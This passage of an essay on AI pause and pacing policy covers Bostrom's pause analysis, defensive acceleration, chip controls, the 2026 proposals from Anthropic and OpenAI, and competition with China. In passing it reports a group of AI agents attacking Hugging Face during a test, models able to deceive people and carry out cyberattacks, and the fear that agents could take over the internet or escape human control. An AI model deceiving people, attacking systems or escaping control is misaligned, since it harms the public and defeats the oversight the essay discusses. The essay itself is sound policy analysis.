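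This makes it harder to justify hurrying on older people's behalf without asking them. Bostrom could still be right about what would lengthen their lives, and he points out that people may disagree about the risks and benefits, or care about their grandchildren.

Many Americans also doubt that the benefits will reach the people who need them most. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* covers another YouGov poll, in which people expected high earners and technology companies to gain and low-paid workers to lose out.

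Americans also disagree about who should be in charge. Bryson Gillette's survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. But in a December Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

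## Slowing down at chosen points and choosing which technologies advance

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but a government that agreed with them would still have to decide what to slow, who would enforce the delay and when it would end. Proposals range from funding more research on protection, which forbids nothing, to banning advanced AI worldwide.

### Bringing protection forward

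In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the second part in a 2023 essay. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in answer to e/acc. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology, but he would focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters that remove viruses and software that is hard to break into. He also worries about giving anyone the power to hold technology back, so he prefers defences that people can adopt without a central authority.

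Defensive acceleration needs no enforcement and involves no pause that someone must later lift. It doesn't make sick people wait longer for a cure unless it uses money that would have paid for one. It fails if the protective technology still arrives too late, which is likely when companies are spending far more on the dangerous technology.

A more basic objection is that protective and dangerous technologies are often the same. The computer scientist Dawn Song points out that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. The same agent could help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Similarly, one of the main methods for training chatbots to follow instructions, which came partly from safety research, also helped turn chatbots into popular products.

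People can sometimes control who gets a technology first. Suppose an AI agent can find 100 flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital gets the agent three months before any criminal does. If the hospital repairs 90 flaws in that time, criminals will find ten instead of 100. This is an improvement, but one remaining flaw may be enough for a break-in.

Some protective technologies are easy to separate from dangerous ones. A ventilation system that removes viruses from a classroom doesn't help anyone design a virus. AI safety is harder to separate because researchers learn the most from powerful models, which somebody has to build first.

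### Who pauses, and for how long

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause: a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead, a government moratorium, and an international prohibition.

Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a less careful rival. If the leader launched today, the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent, and each month of safety work lowers this by one percentage point. If the rival launched, the risk would be 30 percent. The leader can wait six months and reduce its risk to 14 percent, but after that the rival may launch first. If the rival agreed to delay its launch by another six months, the leader could use that time to reduce its risk to 8 percent. A company that pauses alone has to enforce the pause on itself. It may misjudge its lead, or may have already used it up on an earlier, less important pause.

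A government moratorium applies to every developer in the country, so none loses ground to a domestic rival. Regulators and courts enforce it, and the law sets a date or condition for ending it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Congress could meet that condition by passing weak regulations, or leave the pause in force for decades by passing none. A condition based on what developers can show about their systems would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to be able to verify it.

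An international prohibition also binds foreign rivals, but it needs inspectors who can find hidden work and penalties for states that break the rules. In 2025 Buterin suggested a temporary version in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new electronic signatures every week from three international bodies. Those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding the signatures. The same signatures would work for every chip, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. This control would have to be added to the chips before an emergency, when the reasons for it are least obvious.

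Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk, want the strictest limits because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They would require international monitoring of any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. If a state refused to shut down an illegal data centre, they would have other states destroy the data centre by force as a last resort.

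A limit on chips would eventually stop working without the ban on research. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. It would need about 100 chips in ten years and fewer than eight in fourteen years, so inspectors who only counted chips would at some point miss it. Research is also harder to police than data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide.

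The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a delay so long that many people alive now would be dead. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could manage it safely. Bostrom's basic model also recommends never launching superintelligence if the risk is 99 percent and safety work achieves nothing, so his disagreement with them is mainly about how large the risk is and how far people can reduce it, and not necessarily about how much people alive now matter.

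### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Some concern credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If governments ignore a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning.

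A badly designed pause may also stop the wrong work. Companies might fill in forms that do nothing to reduce the dangers, while research moves to less careful developers or continues in secret. An exemption for national security might push AI into military projects, which the public can't easily oversee.

Other items on the list are political. A campaign for a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically important and so intensify the competition it was meant to reduce. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or go to war over accusations of cheating. The campaign might radicalise some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against it and cut funding for safety researchers. A pause could also cause a recession, and enforcing it might require enough surveillance to make governments more authoritarian.

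The danger may also grow during the pause. People would remain exposed to existing AI and to other threats that better AI might have reduced, and an overhang might build up. Finally, a pause that politicians presented as brief might never end.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and he says his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy. Several of the failures are reasons to design the pause better, for example by leaving out the military exemption. But preventing one failure can make another more likely. Inspectors need broad powers to find secret laboratories, and inspectors who can search any building may become a danger themselves.

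The worry about credibility has been partly tested. Governments ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly asked for the means to slow AI down. The earlier call evidently didn't make such a request impossible, though the attack on Hugging Face may have revived an argument people had stopped taking seriously.

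Grace thinks people dismiss slowing down too easily. She points out that some of them would attempt the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence but call it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. They also tend to treat partial restraint as worthless. If a regulation stops seven out of ten dangerous projects, the other three are still dangerous, but it gives people more time.

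She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes it. It is weaker evidence about AI, which has attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, as penicillin had not in 1928.

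Grace's first guess about whether to try slowing down is a strong "probably", though she doesn't claim to have shown that any particular slowdown would work.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

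The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, although CNN reported it under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this limited request helped it attract signatures. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry are worried, but we can infer little from it about which policy they would support.

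Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

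He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn how to control later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the value of a pause depends heavily on when it happens.

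His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

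Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call to pace AI but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

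*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two further measures that would slow development directly. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait, and could also block models above certain capability levels if safety had not improved to match. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

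A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would have little effect while each generation took six months to build, but it would matter much more if AI cut that time to two weeks. It could still fail if each generation were a huge advance, or if companies took many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable" on its own.

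Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Moving staff this way is differential development inside a single company. But Diario TI also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed over the past year. If a company works twice as fast as before but loses six weeks, it still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months.

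The same day, OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, starting with their ability to reliably monitor what a model does. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

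OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. But InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that comes from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A company's systems could therefore become much more capable without their perplexity falling far enough to cross a threshold.

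The table shows where these proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What would end the delay | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Not specified | An incident hotline between the United States and China, but no agreed way to slow AI |
| Amodei's law | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, or matching progress on safety | An outline; Anthropic follows a weaker version |
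| OpenAI's limits | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards | A proposal to other companies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The federal government | New regulations; never for superintelligence | Introduced, but not law |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | States that sign a treaty | No fixed end | No treaty |

Amodei's first step has advanced furthest. OpenAI promised to match it, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided everything "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect trade secrets.

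### Critics who want more than pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from rules that keep its competitors behind. This is a good reason for a public agency to set the rules, as Amodei's November outline proposes, though it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

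Other critics doubt that his rules would prevent a disaster. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time could mean endorsing reckless companies. Their objection also applies to OpenAI's thresholds. It supports a broader halt only if people can use that time to develop better tests or are prepared never to build the systems.

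Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

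### The argument from competition with China

President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Associated Press reported at the end of the month that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Democrats' victory in November may improve the chances of a law, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

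Amodei also worries about China. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down without losing the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

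Amodei estimates that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But if a law added 90 days to every generation of models and Chinese developers kept to their own pace, two generations could use up six months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is safer than this suggests, because he doubts that Chinese companies would push far beyond the most advanced American models. If they mostly follow, slowing the leader would also slow them, though nobody knows whether they would still follow if the leader stopped for a year.

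Chip controls could protect America's lead while its companies slow down, but they make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Romero. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it permanently behind. A limit that applied equally to both countries would be easier for China to accept, but American politicians would have to give up some of their country's advantage.

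The argument from competition also combines the fear that an authoritarian government would misuse AI with the fear that nobody could control it. The first fear is a reason to want a democracy to build AI first, but someone with the second has much less reason to care who wins, since an American system that escaped human control could be as deadly as a Chinese one.

### Whether companies can slow down while they compete

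In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make more powerful models safe enough, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since American laboratories are usually only a few months ahead of one another, that exception could apply most of the time.

This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic, founded with safety as a central aim, withdrew its promise before a dangerous model had forced it to stop. Later in the year, however, OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September, and Anthropic then began its six-week delay. Companies seem willing to give up days or weeks of work voluntarily, but that is far less than the sixteen months of rapid safety progress in Bostrom's scenarios. A News reports that OpenAI cites the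 competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards.

Self-interest may not be enough to make companies slow down. Suppose two companies would each earn 50 if they shared the market, and one would earn 100 if it won alone. If both hurry, the risk of a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing is 30 percent, so each can expect to earn 35. If both slow down, the risk is 10 percent and each can expect 45, so both would prefer to slow down together. But a company that hurries while the other waits wins the whole market, and it can expect more than 45 unless its own system has at least a 55 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

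Grace is therefore right that nobody needs a treaty to stop people from building something they expect to destroy them. The difficult cases are risks of 10 or 20 percent, which would be terrible for the world but may still seem worth taking to a company that expects to win. Fines or the threat of losing a licence could change that company's decision within one country. Between countries, each side would need a way to check that the other had slowed down, and a reason to expect that cheating would do the cheater more harm than good.

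A company could also promise to stop if its main rivals did. The company would lose nothing if they refused, and the promise would show whether competition was really what prevented a pause. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it.
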